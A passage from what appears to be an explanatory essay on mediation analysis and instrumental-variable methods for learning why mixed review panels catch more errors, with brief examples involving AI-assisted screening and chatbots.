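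But this experiment tests the rule, and a rule can change more than the amount of disagreement. It may lengthen meetings, annoy people, or lead them to raise token objections unlike those they would raise if they were worried. A researcher who wants to explain why mixed panels do better has to assume that required disagreement works like spontaneous disagreement. This matters less to the company, because it is deciding whether to adopt the rule.

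The company could also try to remove the suspected mechanism, voiced disagreement, by having members vote without talking. If mixed panels kept their whole advantage, voiced disagreement would be unlikely to be the reason for it. But the company would have to compare the advantage of mixed panels with and without discussion. Detecting a difference between those two advantages takes about four times as many panels as detecting an average advantage of the same size across both procedures. A ban on talking also stops people sharing facts, so if the advantage disappeared, the company still wouldn't know whether it had come from disagreement.

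In 2021, John Bullock and Donald Green proposed another approach, which is to use several treatments that change the mediator by different amounts. The company might try a form with space for one objection, a member whose job is to argue against approval, and a full round of objections from everybody. Suppose these add 0.5, 1 and 2 units of disagreement. If the panels then catch 0.25, 0.5 and 1 more errors, each unit of disagreement seems to help them catch half an error more. If they catch half an error more under all three treatments, a better explanation is something the treatments have in common, such as making people take the job more seriously.

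This approach, instrumental variable estimation, divides a treatment's effect on the outcome by its effect on the mediator. With only one treatment, it can repeat the original mistake. Mixing the panels in the example adds 0.5 caught errors and 1 unit of disagreement, so the method would again credit each unit of disagreement with half a caught error, because it assumes that mixing works only through disagreement. Adding the objection rule as a second treatment would reveal the problem, since the rule could add a unit of disagreement without adding any caught errors. Even with several treatments, the method assumes that their other effects on the number of errors caught are unrelated to how much disagreement they cause. That assumption could easily fail, because a full round of objections would cause the most disagreement and also take the most time. Each treatment also needs its own panels,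 and few companies can spare hundreds of them.

Asking participants why they succeeded is easier than running an experiment, but their answers are unreliable. The people who described clever ways of questioning Anthropic's chatbot, for example, may mostly have been deferring to it. Their accounts are still useful for deciding which mechanism to test.

### When the reason can stay unknown

An institution doesn't need to know why a procedure works if it plans to adopt the whole procedure under similar conditions. A clinic can copy the Swedish breast-screening programme without knowing how much of the benefit comes from the AI's marks and how much from sorting the mammograms. If mixed panels catch more errors in a company's own randomised trial, the company can keep using them without knowing whether disagreement, specialist knowledge or careful reading was the cause.

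The reason a team did better matters more when the company wants to keep one part of a procedure and drop the rest. Even then, it can often test the cheaper version directly. Our company can randomly assign cases to uniform panels with an objection rule or mixed panels without one, then compare how many errors each catches. It will need enough cases to rule out a difference that matters, but it won't have to estimate an indirect effect.

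Knowing why a team did better is most useful when no such test is possible, for example because the company has to choose a procedure for an AI system that doesn't exist yet. If mixed panels do better because someone on them understands exclusion clauses, their advantage may disappear once a new system summarises those clauses correctly. It's more likely to last if it comes from members checking each other's assumptions. A company with only a mediation analysis should treat both explanations as possible, and plant new errors when the new system arrives.
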